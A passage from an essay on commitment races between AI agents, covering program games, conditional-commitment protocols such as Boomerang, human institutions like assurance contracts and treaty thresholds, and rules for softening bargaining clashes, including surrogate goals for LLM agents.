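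Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other, with nine chances to revise them. The first programs examined the opponent's code most, while later ones relied more on how the opponent had behaved so far. Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. This is encouraging for agents that meet repeatedly, but two agents in a single bargain have no past behaviour to go by. The experiment also covered only two games, neither like Chicken, and gave the agents full access to each other's code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code or strategies may be impractical. A company might refuse because the code is valuable or would show a rival how the agent bargains in general.

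### What the folk theorem proves

Kalai and colleagues generalize from programs to commitment devices. A commitment device is anything that picks its owner's action based on which device the other player has chosen. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce may hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's type. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice, and when both spouses do so, they cooperate.

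The spouses can also go without a lawyer. Kalai and colleagues require that players always have the option not to commit, and that no device respond to what an uncommitted player does. In the 70–30 game, A's device could therefore treat B differently for not committing, but it could not make A's action depend on whether an uncommitted B waits or locks in. This rules out "I wait if you wait" as a response to an uncommitted agent that waits, but it allows the harsher rule that requires a matching commitment.

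Their main result is a folk theorem, the name game theorists use for results showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable, originally in games that the same players repeat. It says that for any two-player game with finitely many actions, there is a set of voluntary commitment devices that lets the players reach, in some equilibrium, each feasible outcome that gives both of them at least their threat values. A player's threat value is the most that player can secure when the other does everything possible to keep that player's payoff down. The feasible outcomes include those the players can reach together through a shared random choice.

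In the 70–30 game, the worst B can do to A is lock in, and A can still get 30 by waiting. The same holds with the roles reversed, so each agent's threat value is 30. The theorem therefore covers every division from 70–30 to 30–70, as well as some wasteful outcomes. A mediator can support almost exactly the same range by punishing refusers.

Tennenholtz had already proved a similar theorem for programs, but his covers only outcomes that players can reach by randomising separately. The difference matters when players can't share what they are contesting. Suppose two agents get 2 each if both fight and nothing if neither does, while a lone fighter gets 10 and its opponent gets nothing. If they randomise separately, with the same probability of fighting, they do best when that probability is 5/8, which gives each an average of 3⅛. If they flip a shared coin to decide which one fights, each gets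 an average of 5.

The agents can toss the coin without an outsider. In a contract that Kalai and colleagues describe, two people who both want an indivisible item each seal a number, 1 or 2, in an envelope. One gets the item if the numbers match, and the other gets it if they don't. Either person can make the odds even by choosing a number at random, whatever the other does. If the agents open the envelopes themselves, the contract would also need a rule for what happens when the one that opens second sees that it has lost and refuses to open its envelope.

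A wide range of possible outcomes is useful, but agents still have to settle on the same one. Kalai and colleagues compare this problem to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think people would usually agree on a contract by talking first. That seems right for two parties who mostly want a deal, but agents in a commitment race may each insist on the contract that suits them best. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) looks for joint commitments that improve the result however the players would have played the original game, which avoids choosing among equilibria.

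The theorem also assumes that both players know the game's payoffs. Private information can prevent agreement even when each side could prove what it knows. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) describe a country with a strong army that can prove its strength only by admitting inspectors, who would also discover its weak point. It keeps them out, its rival underestimates it, and the two countries go to war. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional too, so that the country admits inspectors only if its rival has adopted a matching commitment, which can rule out an attack on the weak point. They prove a folk theorem for games in which players can make such conditional commitments and disclosures, but note that current systems lack these abilities.

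For commitment races, the theorem's most important assumption is that the players choose their devices at the same time. If A has visibly locked in 70 before B picks a device, B does best to wait, and making its own commitment conditional doesn't help. So the theorem shows what agents could achieve with conditional commitments if neither bound itself before the other.

### The Boomerang protocol

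*Boomerang*, a post on an AI safety forum that had appeared by July 2023, proposes a way for agents to make conditional commitments even though they don't commit at the same time. They would commit through a shared system, such as the Ethereum blockchain or a powerful international body. The system has to establish when each agent published its commitment, and committing through it has to be cheaper, easier or more credible than committing elsewhere. The protocol begins with three rules:

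1. Every commitment is tentative for a fixed time after publication and then freezes. Its author can't end this period early, because agents would then race to do so.
2. Before the freeze, the author sends the system a salted hash of its final decision, which is either to keep the commitment or to revert it. It reveals the decision after the freeze. Anyone else who knows the decision before then has the power to cancel the commitment.
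3. A final decision may depend on the final decision about another commitment, but only if the other commitment freezes earlier.

An agent can open an ordinary sealed commitment early to frighten its opponent. Under Boomerang, the second rule counters this by letting the opponent cancel a demand if the agent making it proves that it has decided to keep it. The third rule prevents circular promises by letting each decision depend only on decisions that freeze before it.

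According to the post, a promise such as "If I came second, I Swerve" might be enough for a game as simple as Chicken. But to define "coming second", an agent would have to know in advance every commitment the others could make. In real disputes, it may not be obvious that two commitments are incompatible, and the tentative period gives the agents time to find out.

### A game of Chicken with a minute to reconsider

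In the post's example, Alice and Bob each get −100 if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 10, and the one who swerves gets −20 for driving into a shrubbery and ruining the car's paint. Commitments stay tentative for one minute, and the drivers have three minutes before they might collide.

After one second, Alice publishes a commitment to dare. A second later, Bob, who hasn't seen it, publishes the same commitment. If both commitments were irrevocable, the drivers would be certain to crash. Under the protocol, Alice's commitment freezes at 1:01 and Bob's at 1:02, so Bob may make his decision depend on Alice's, but she can't make hers depend on his. At 0:53, he sends the hash of a decision to revert if Alice doesn't. At 0:55, she sends the hash of a decision not to revert. Both reveal their decisions after the freeze, so Alice dares and gets 10, while Bob swerves and gets −20.

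Bob's condition is a safe choice. If Alice reverts, he gets 10, the same as he would by keeping his commitment no matter what. If she doesn't, he gets −20 instead of −100. Alice can expect him to see this, so she has good reason to keep her own commitment. Bob can't frighten her by deciding to dare regardless, because she can't see his decision before hers freezes.

The outcome is still poor, because the drivers chose their commitments almost without thinking. Bob might notice during the first minute that both would gain if they both stopped and he publicly declared Alice the braver driver and paid her 1. She would then get 11 instead of 10, and he would get −1 instead of −20. But under the third rule, Alice would have to give up her commitment first, without any assurance that Bob would do his part.

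A fourth rule therefore lets an agent allow an earlier commitment to depend on its own later one. At 0:37, Bob publishes the new arrangement as a tentative commitment, which will freeze at 1:37, and allows Alice to make her decision depend on it. She seals a decision to revert if he goes through with it. Bob then has a strong reason to go through with it, since he would otherwise be back at −20.

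Alice doesn't have to accept this permission. As long as her commitment can't depend on Bob's, he has to give way to it, which gives her an advantage. The arrangement would save 20 in total, but Bob's first offer gives her only 1, so she could refuse and hold out for more. If she holds out too long, Bob may have no time to make another offer. The post suggests forbidding offers close to the freeze and making agents wait a little before they refuse one, so that both sides know which offer is the last.

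### The earlier agent keeps its advantage

Boomerang lets an agent undo its commitment, which removes the first premise of the first mover's advantage, but only during the tentative period. This mainly helps an agent that committed before hearing that another had. It can prevent a great many clashes, but agents still gain by committing first.

In the 70–30 game, the agent that publishes its demand first would get 70 and the other would get 30. Both would therefore publish as soon as they could, as they would under any rule that lets the earlier demand stand. An agent that was always slower would always get 30, and the fourth rule wouldn't help it, because no division of 100 gives both agents more than they already have. The faster agent may also demand more than 70 if it expects the other to back down whenever their demands conflict.

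Under the post's proposal, agents would still race at the very beginning, but everything after that is meant to be independent of speed. This could still be a considerable improvement, because an agent would only have to publish a demand quickly, and could then use the tentative period to study the situation before anything became final.

A commitment process can be designed so that the order of moves doesn't matter. In *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008), players may change their announced actions as often as they like before the game, but they incur a penalty each time. With two players and two actions, there is a single equilibrium, regardless of who moves when. An agent's commitment power comes from its payoffs and the size of its switching penalties. If a mediator penalised changes instead of favouring the earlier commitment, agents might have less to gain from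 speed. But they would then care a great deal about how the mediator set the penalties.

### Ways around the protocol

A commenter on the Boomerang post objected that whoever commits first would rather use an irrevocable commitment than a tentative one. A defender of the protocol replied that Alice loses nothing by using it, because her commitment freezes before Bob's and he then has to give way. This is true only if Bob can't commit another way. While Alice's commitment is still tentative, Bob could visibly bind himself to dare outside the system. Alice would then do best to revert, since −20 is better than −100, and Bob would get 10. If Alice foresees this, she too has reason to bind herself outside the system from the start. The protocol therefore works only if outside commitments are penalized enough to deter agents from making them, which is mostly a problem of getting agents to adopt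 the protocol.

An agent can also get around the second rule without leaving the system. Suppose Bob announces publicly that he will dare no matter what happens. He pays a proxy to write out this decision, add a secret salt, and submit the hash in his name. Nobody else knows the salt, so nobody else can cancel the commitment by proving what the hash contains. If the proxy is known to be reliable, Alice will believe the announcement while she can still revert. The post leaves open how to make such proxies unworkable. AI agents might find them especially easy to set up, since one agent could create another for the purpose and let others inspect it.

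The timing of a hash can also reveal information. An agent that seals its decision immediately after publishing a commitment probably hasn't decided to revert, so agents might race to seal early. The post suggests accepting hashes only after part of the tentative period has passed. The fourth rule can also bring back circular promises if a chain of permissions loops back to its start. To address this, the post suggests that if an agent lets an earlier commitment depend on its own, it should give up the right to depend on anything that freezes between the two.

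Reputation is harder to deal with. An agent that expects many encounters may dare even when another agent has committed first, accepting a crash now so that others will give way later. In the post's game, Alice gets −20 if she reverts. If she keeps her commitment, she gets −100 if Bob dares anyway and 10 if he doesn't. So she should revert if she thinks the chance that he will dare anyway is above 3/11, or about 27%. A few crashes might be enough to give Bob a reputation for this, and he would then get 10 despite being slower.

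The post considers making all agents anonymous, but this would also destroy the good reputations that help agents cooperate. Another possibility is to erase the identity of any agent that behaves ruthlessly, but others would then take a new identity as evidence of ruthlessness, so the agent would regain its reputation for being ruthless.

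## Human institutions for promises that bind only if others join

People already use a simple kind of conditional commitment, a promise that takes effect only once enough others have made it. Eighteen American states have made such a promise about how to choose the president, and governments and crowdfunding campaigns use them too. These promises work well when everyone wants the same result and each fears being the only one to contribute. But agents in a commitment race want different shares of the same thing, and one of them may do better by staying out or by joining last.

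### Assurance contracts

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok 1998) describes a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. If the others build it, a resident gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying at home. If the others don't, a resident who helps loses 100 in wasted effort, and one who stays at home gets 0. Staying at home is better either way, because the resident can free-ride if the others build the dike and avoids wasted effort if they don't.

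An assurance contract prevents the wasted effort. The mayor announces that work will start only if enough people turn up to finish the dike, so a resident who turns up alone loses nothing. A free-rider still gets 950 instead of 900. The mayor can prevent free-riding too by starting work only if everyone in town agrees. A resident who refuses then gets 0, because the dike won't be built.

But now a single refusal, even a mistaken one, means the dike isn't built and the town floods. A resident who expects somebody else to refuse also has nothing to gain by agreeing, so pessimism can be self-fulfilling. Tabarrok points out that with 25 residents the game has over 33 million equilibria, and the town gets its dike in only one of them.

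In his solution, the dominant assurance contract, an entrepreneur offers to provide something at a fixed price if enough people accept, and promises a bonus to everyone who accepted if too few do. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a later essay by Tabarrok, uses the example of a project worth $100 to each person, at a price of $80. Suppose there are ten people, all must accept, and the bonus is $5. Someone who accepts gains $20 if the other nine do too, and $5 if they don't. Someone who refuses gets nothing in either case. Accepting is therefore the best choice whatever the others do, and the entrepreneur never has to pay the bonus. The essay cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts increased the provision of public goods.

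The entrepreneur has to know roughly what the project is worth to people. If it is worth only $60 to one of the ten, that person will refuse to pay $80, and the entrepreneur will owe the other nine a total of $45. Requiring only nine acceptances would allow for one such person, but if the project is worth $100 to everyone, each would rather be the one who doesn't pay. Tabarrok analyzes a case in which each person's value is known only to them and is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. With a large group, the entrepreneur earns most by requiring about half to accept. The contract then succeeds only about half the time, even if the project costs nothing to provide.

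*Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a LessWrong post, argues that for this kind of reason the contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions. The post adds that advanced AI might do better, because it could predict more accurately what agents want and because agents might make their code public.

### The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact

Americans elect their president through 538 electors, and nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who wins that state. A candidate can therefore become president with fewer votes nationwide than an opponent, as George W. Bush did in 2000 and Donald Trump did in 2016. States that join the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact promise to give their electors to the winner of the national vote instead. The promise takes effect only when the members together have at least 270 electors, a majority.

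The compact's members, 18 states and the District of Columbia, now have 222 electoral votes, according to National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*. NPR's *Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners become* (2026) reports that Virginia was the latest to join, in April 2026. The compact will govern an election only if it has enough members on 20 July of that year.

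The trigger makes it safe to join early. The America First Policy Institute's *The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact* (2026), a brief against the compact, objects that in 2024 every member would have had to give its electors to Trump, although most members are strongly Democratic. Without the trigger, a state that joined early would have run this risk while the other states kept their existing rules. Because of the trigger, the first members have been able to wait twenty years for the rest without losing influence.

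States also gain nothing by free-riding. Once the compact is in force, its members' electors decide the election by themselves, and votes cast in other states count towards the national vote like any others. But a closely divided state can gain by keeping the compact out of force, because candidates court states where a few votes can swing all of the electors. The New Republic's *Democrats Win Enough Seats Nationwide to End Electoral College* reports that Nevada's governor vetoed the compact in 2019 because it would hurt the state's role in presidential elections.

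In November 2026, Democrats won full control of the governments of Pennsylvania, Michigan, Arizona, Wisconsin and Nevada. The compact needs 48 more electors, and all five states together would bring it to 283. Sheehan, in *Will 2028 Be Decided by the Popular Vote?*, notes that Pennsylvania, Michigan and any two of the others would be enough. Pennsylvania has 19 electors and Michigan has 15. Without Pennsylvania, the other four states would add 42, and without Michigan, the other four would add 46, so either state could block this route. None of the other three could do so alone. New Hampshire's four electors could make up for Michigan's absence but not for Pennsylvania's.

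Pennsylvania could probably demand little for joining last, because the compact counts every vote equally wherever the voter lives and so contains no shares to negotiate. A state that wanted more would have to ask for an unrelated favour. The parties do disagree about whether the change is good. Homeland Security Newswire's *Midterms Could Prove Fatal to Electoral College* reports that only states under full Democratic control have joined. A trigger can reassure a state that wants the national vote to decide the election, but it gives other states no reason to join.

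### Two kinds of treaty threshold

Setting a threshold means deciding how many parties can refuse before the agreement fails. Any one of 44 listed countries can block the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because it takes effect 180 days after all of them have ratified it, as Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), 179 countries are now parties, but nine of the 44 are not. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty is therefore still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature.

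The list protects a nuclear power from giving up tests while a rival on the list stays outside the treaty. It also gives each country on the list a veto. Russia ratified the treaty without waiting for the United States, which did not follow. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says Moscow withdrew its ratification to put itself on the same footing as Washington. Countries have nevertheless mostly stopped testing. The head of the treaty's organisation counts fewer than 12 explosions in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. It is uncertain how long this will last, since in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing.

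The Paris Agreement on climate change could take effect only after at least 55 parties, together producing at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. No single country could block it, because none produces more than 45% of emissions. Governments adopted the agreement in December 2015, and it took effect less than a year later. The threshold was probably not the only reason it took effect so quickly, because each country sets its own target and so commits to little by joining.

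A lower threshold removes the veto by letting an agreement take effect without some of the parties. Two agents dividing 100 can't lower the threshold, because any agreement between them needs both. Either agent can block it, just as each of the nine countries holding up the test ban treaty can.

### Experiments with conditional contributions

The thresholds described so far are the same for everyone. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) let each person choose their own by sending a message of the form "I am willing to contribute if at least k people contribute in total". They proved that, under certain assumptions about how people revise their messages, every outcome that lasts is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.

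An earlier working paper, *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015), describes the experiment in detail. 195 people, mostly students, were put into groups of five that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, participants had 10 points to keep or put into a common project, and every contribution paid 6 points to each member of the group. Each member therefore ended the round with 30 points if all five contributed and 10 if nobody did. In some groups, members simply chose whether to contribute. In the others, each member stated how many of the other four would have to contribute for them to do so too, and a computer found the largest set of contributors that met everyone's conditions.

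In the last ten rounds, people who could set conditions contributed 93% of the time, compared with 60% in the ordinary groups. In a second version, each member had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the project, and nobody knew who these members were. Among those who did benefit, the rates were 81% and 53%.

The improvement took time to appear. When everyone knew what the project was worth to the others, groups with and without conditions contributed at similar rates in the early rounds. A single round has many equilibria, including one in which nobody contributes, and the groups needed practice to find a good one. A one-off bargain doesn't allow that practice. In the version with hidden values, contributions also fell sharply at the end, partly because some participants tried to free-ride on a settled arrangement, which then broke down.

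The theory predicted the groups' final outcomes better than it predicted how people would revise their messages along the way. It assumes that people avoid messages that could commit them to contributing in an outcome worse for them than the current one. Only about half of the messages fit its full description of how people revise them. But 14 of the 20 groups that could set conditions settled on a stable outcome, which was efficient in every case.

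An efficient outcome can still be lopsided. Suppose four members each promise to contribute if three others do, and the fifth refuses. The four get 24 each and the fifth gets 34. None of the four can gain by withdrawing, because the others' promises would lapse and everyone would be back at 10. The fifth would fall to 30 by joining. This is much like the 70–30 outcome. The four could each promise to contribute only if all the others do, so that the fifth would get 10 by refusing, but then a refusal would also leave the four with 10 each instead of 24.

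*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2019) extended the method to contributions of any size. Each person makes two offers, each to give a certain amount if the group's total reaches a certain level. A person can use one offer to protect the current arrangement and the other to propose a more ambitious one. When participants knew one another's payoffs, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient. Contributions were again higher than in groups that couldn't make conditional offers, and they held up over time even when participants didn't know one another's payoffs.

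### When the parties want different shares

In the example with ten people, the project costs $800 and is worth $1,000 to them in total, so there is $200 to gain. An equal price of $80 gives each person $20 of it. Now suppose the price is still open, and one of them visibly commits to paying nothing. The other nine can cover the cost by paying about $89 each, which still leaves them $11 better off than without the project. The holdout gains $100 instead of $20. But if two people do this, the remaining eight have to pay $100 each and gain nothing, and if three do, the project fails. The ten are then in a commitment race over who will refuse to pay. (The calculations here are illustrations, as before.)

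Tabarrok's entrepreneur avoids this by offering everyone the same take-it-or-leave-it terms, which makes the entrepreneur the first mover. By charging just under $100 each, the entrepreneur can keep nearly all of the $200. Tabarrok expects competition between entrepreneurs to push the price down towards $80. Without competition, an assurance contract can get everyone to join and still leave almost all the gains with whoever wrote it.

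A further difficulty in the 70–30 game is that an agent that refuses to sign a contract can still lock in 70, whereas someone who refuses to help with the dike ends up with no dike. Suppose A and B can each sign a promise to wait that is void unless both sign. If either refuses, they race, and the winner gets 70 and the loser 30. An agent should refuse to sign if it thinks it has a better than even chance of winning. If 16% of races end in a clash, it should refuse only if it expects to win at least 74% of the rest. Agents that know they are evenly matched would both sign, much as the townspeople would agree to build the dike. A much faster agent would refuse, and so would two agents that each wrongly believed they were much faster.

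A bonus for signing alone doesn't persuade the faster agent, B, to sign. It would compensate A if B refused, but B refuses because it hopes to get 70 instead of 50. To persuade an agent that was certain of winning, a mediator would again have to pay more than 20.

The contract could instead give the faster agent, A, a larger share. Suppose 16% of races still end in a clash and A wins 90% of the others. A then expects about 55 from racing, and B about 29. Both would do better under a contract that gave A anything from 56 to 71 and B the rest. But they could still race over which division in that range to adopt.

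## What happens when demands still clash

Sealed and conditional commitments can still turn out to be incompatible. Two agents that seal demands of 55 and 50 get nothing, and so may two programs that were each looking for a partner with slightly different wording. Agents could limit the damage by agreeing beforehand what happens when their demands don't fit together, or by each building such a rule into its own commitment. The difficulty is that fear of a clash also keeps demands down, so a rule that makes clashes cheaper may make greed cheaper too. (The calculations with the 70–30 game are again illustrations.)

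### Losses in proportion to the overlap

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, the post that advised agents to commit before simulating each other, also proposes a rule for overlapping demands. Each agent commits to demanding a share of a pie and to penalizing the other agent for taking more than that demand leaves over. It first destroys the excess, then destroys a further half point of the other agent's share for every point by which its own share falls short of its demand.

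In the post's example, both agents demand 51. Each provisionally takes 50, which is 1 more than the other's demand allows, so each loses 1 and has 49. Each is now 2 short of its demand and destroys another 1, leaving both with 48. Now each is 3 short, and the shares keep falling, to 47.5, then 47.25, towards a limit of 47. The agents can skip these steps and go straight to 47.

The limit is easy to derive for any pair of equal demands. Let each agent demand d, let r be the penalty rate, and let x be the share each ends up with. Each starts with what the other's demand leaves over, 100 − d, and loses r for every point by which the other falls short:

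x = (100 − d) − r(d − x)

Solving for x gives

x = (100 − d(1 + r)) / (1 − r)

If this is negative, nothing is left. The table shows the result for three penalty rates.

| Both demand | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 48.5 | 47 |
| 55 | 45 | 42.5 | 35 |
| 60 | 40 | 35 | 20 |
| 70 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

At the post's rate of 0.5, each point that both agents demand above 50 lowers each agent's payoff by 3. The rule therefore protects them well when their demands are only slightly incompatible, but two agents that both demand 70 still get nothing.

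A rate of zero looks best in the table, and the post explains why it fails. Suppose A demands 70 and B demands 50. If each agent only destroys the other's excess, A keeps 50, which is as much as it would have got by demanding 50. It loses nothing by asking for 70, and it gains if B turns out to have asked for only 30. With a rate of 0.5, the same demands leave A with 30 and B with 10. A should then ask for 70 only if it thinks B is more likely to ask for 30 than for 50. With a rate of 0.2, A ends up with 45, and a chance of 20% is enough to make the gamble worthwhile. If a clash left both with nothing, the chance would have to be above 5/7. So a lower rate wastes less when agents make honest mistakes, but it also does less to discourage greed. (These thresholds ignore anything left over when the demands add up to less than 100. The post suggests that agents also make backup commitments to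 divide such a remainder.)

The author later found a flaw in the rule that applies here too, which is that agents are tempted to make an exception for opponents that committed blindly. If B meets a blind demand for 70, it gets 30 by giving way, but only 10 if it insists on 50 and both sides apply the penalties. The author now claims only that the rule can stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster when both sides have already committed.

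Agents can apply the rule without help if each can destroy part of what the other holds, a fraction of a point at a time, but few contested things allow this. A mediator that holds the 100 could pay 35 to each agent that demanded 55. It could also set a single rate for both agents and keep it below 1, since at higher rates each penalty increases the other until nothing is left. After paying the agents, the mediator would still hold 30 that both of them want, so it must be unable to give them that money later.

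### Refusing at random

An agent that can only accept or refuse an offer can still respond by degrees if it accepts with a probability that depends on the offer. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* takes such a policy from *planecrash*, a work of fiction co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. If two parties have 12 units to divide and one proposes to keep 7, the other should accept with a probability just under 6/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than the 6 units it could have had by proposing an equal split.

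In the 70–30 game, B would accept 30 with a probability just under 50/70, or about 71%. A then expects just under 50 from demanding 70, so it gains nothing by making the demand. B expects about 21, compared with 30 if it always gave way. B refuses just over two times in seven, which is also how often the punishing mediator had to lock in for a lone delegator. B would refuse less often if the demand were more moderate. It would refuse a demand for 90 about 44% of the time, but a demand for 55 only 9% of the time.

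A commenter on the post proposed the simpler policy of accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. This also makes an equal split the proposer's best offer, but it wastes far more, because an agent using it would reject half of all equal splits and accept an offer of 30 only 30% of the time.

Other commenters pointed out a problem with repeated offers. Suppose A demands 70 and, if B refuses, offers an equal split instead. If B accepts the second offer, A expects about 64 overall and B about 36, so A gains by starting with a greedy demand. B could refuse all second offers, but then it would also turn down those A had a good reason to improve, such as learning that its own alternatives were worse than it thought, and B often can't tell these from offers that follow a deliberately greedy demand.

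A mediator could help by tossing the weighted coin in public and ending the bargaining if the result is that B refuses. Otherwise, B would do better to take the 30 despite the result, and A won't be deterred if it expects this. B doesn't need a mediator if A can read B's program and both trust the source of randomness, though B must still be unable to reopen the deal. Either way, somebody has to know A's payoffs well enough to set the odds. According to the post, an agent that knows nothing about them should refuse outright.

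The policy also requires a view of what is fair. If A demands 55 because it sincerely believes it deserves that much, B will refuse about one time in eleven, which is a small loss for an honest disagreement. One commenter worried that views of fairness could differ much more in complicated real disputes, which might make the policy almost as wasteful as never giving in. A participant in a discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, another post about commitment and decision theory, had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would arrive at compatible ideas of fairness.

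Anthony DiGiovanni has raised the more basic objection that the other side may have committed while expecting a different policy. Demanding 70 from an agent known to use this policy is irrational, but if A committed to demanding 70 because it thought almost everyone would give way, B's policy comes too late to deter it. B then expects to get 21 instead of 30, and the two still clash more than a quarter of the time.

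The post recommends treating such an opponent like any other, even if it is as unresponsive as a stone with "Threat" written on it. A commenter replied that a driver should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder, so agents have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. The post's defence was that one should swerve for natural boulders, but not for an agent that turned itself into one because it expected others to swerve. B can follow this rule only if it knows why A committed. Another commenter thought the situation was symmetrical, because threatener and target each want to be known for threatening or refusing whatever the other does. A mediator could publish B's policy but, like the punishing mediator, it would have to do so before A commits.

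### Renegotiating after a clash

Agents can also change what happens when their demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties that would otherwise go to war over a territory but agree to draw lots instead, with each side's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war. If the territory is worth 100, the sides are evenly matched, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 30, each expects 20 from fighting and 50 from the lottery. Such a change is called a safe Pareto improvement because it leaves all sides at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

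DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the idea to programs that read each other's code. A renegotiation program contains a default program, which makes whatever demand its owner would have made anyway. It runs as follows:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, follow the default.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result is wasteful, compare the improvements that the two programs propose.
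4. If the proposals match, carry them out. Otherwise, follow the default.

Two agents that would have clashed might now get 50 each, but they still clash if A's program proposes 60–40 and B's proposes 40–60. To make a match more likely, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap. The researchers argue that agents needn't fight over this rule, because an agent can make up for an unfavourable one by narrowing its own set.

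The main result identifies outcomes that an agent can safely add to its set. Among the outcomes that waste nothing, each agent has one it likes least. In the 70–30 game, that outcome gives the agent 30, which is what it would get by waiting while the other locks in. A could, for example, offer to replace a clash with a lottery that has a 60% chance of an equal split and a 40% chance of nothing, which gives both agents 30 on average. B gets no more from this than it could have had by giving way, so the offer gives B no new reason to hold out. Neither agent loses anything by making such an offer, and if both make it, neither does worse than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand.

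The value of this guarantee depends on how bad it is to concede. If agents could demand the whole 100, conceding would bring nothing, and the guarantee would be no better than the clash. The guarantee is most valuable when conflict is worse than surrender. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, they will avoid annihilation. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that agents may have beliefs that make them unwilling to accept anything beyond the guaranteed minimum.

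The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The agents commit independently, and neither treats its own choice as evidence about the other's.
- Every commitment is fully credible, and everyone knows this.
- The agents know each other's payoffs and possible strategies.
- No agent expects the other to bargain harder because it has offered the fallback.

The last assumption may not hold. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that if an agent offers the fallback to everyone, the other side has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The agent could withhold the fallback from programs that respond this way, but that might not solve the problem.

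The first assumption and the folk theorem for commitment devices both exclude races in which one agent sees the other's commitment before making its own. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave these sequential cases open, and add that the first agent's decision whether to renegotiate might reveal private information. A mediator could collect both agents' sealed programs before either agent sees the other's. The programs could then renegotiate on the agents' behalf.

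### Why a softer clash can make things worse

A safe Pareto improvement leaves agents better off if they make the same demands as before. Agents that expect to renegotiate may demand more, much as insured people may take more risks. In the 70–30 game, the harm from higher demands can outweigh the benefit.

Suppose each agent gets c after a clash, instead of nothing. If the other agent locks in with probability p, locking in gives 70(1 − p) + cp and waiting gives 50 − 20p. The two are equal when p = 20/(50 − c), which gives the following mixed equilibria:

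| Each agent's payoff from a clash | Chance that each locks in | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 42 |
| 10 | 50% | 40 |
| 20 | 67% | 36.7 |
| 30 | 100% | 30 |

If the agents still locked in only 40% of the time, raising the clash payoff to 30 would give each an expected payoff of 46.8. But with that change, locking in is never worse than waiting. If both always lock in, each gets 30, which satisfies the guarantee but is 12 less than they expected when a clash left them with nothing.

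If the clash payoff is above 30, locking in is always better than waiting, so both agents do it and each gets that payoff. Softening the clash therefore helps in equilibrium only if it raises the clash payoff above 42 for each agent. A mediator that replaced every clash with an equal split would achieve this, since both agents would demand 70 and get 50. But they would first have to agree on the split, and an agent accustomed to locking in would do badly against one that had not joined the arrangement.

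Before agreeing to soften clashes, an agent should therefore ask whether its partner will demand more as a result. It could check whether the partner would make the same demand if the agent refused to take part. A stricter test is whether the partner would have made the same demand if it had never expected clashes to be softened. This is much harder to check, because a partner that has long expected softer clashes may have based many earlier decisions on that expectation, including how to train the agent that now bargains for it.

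### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to protect whoever the agent acts for, while leaving the agent as averse to a clash as before. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob has instructed his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to make Bob's agent give in. But if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat,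 Bob is unharmed.

Bob can do this alone, and he doesn't have to judge how strong Alice's position is or offer her a fair deal. But Alice must believe that his agent cares about burned money. She also has no particular reason to switch to the harmless threat if the agent treats the two threats exactly alike. Bob could encourage her to switch by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, though this carries some risk if she doesn't notice the surrogate goal.

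Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt the goal, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly surrogate. Simply prompting a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, and so did a procedure that queried the model in three separate conversations. The model first decided whether the text contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as the ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten threat in a conversation that left out the original. This separation matters because a model that knows nobody will really be hurt may be less inclined to give in.

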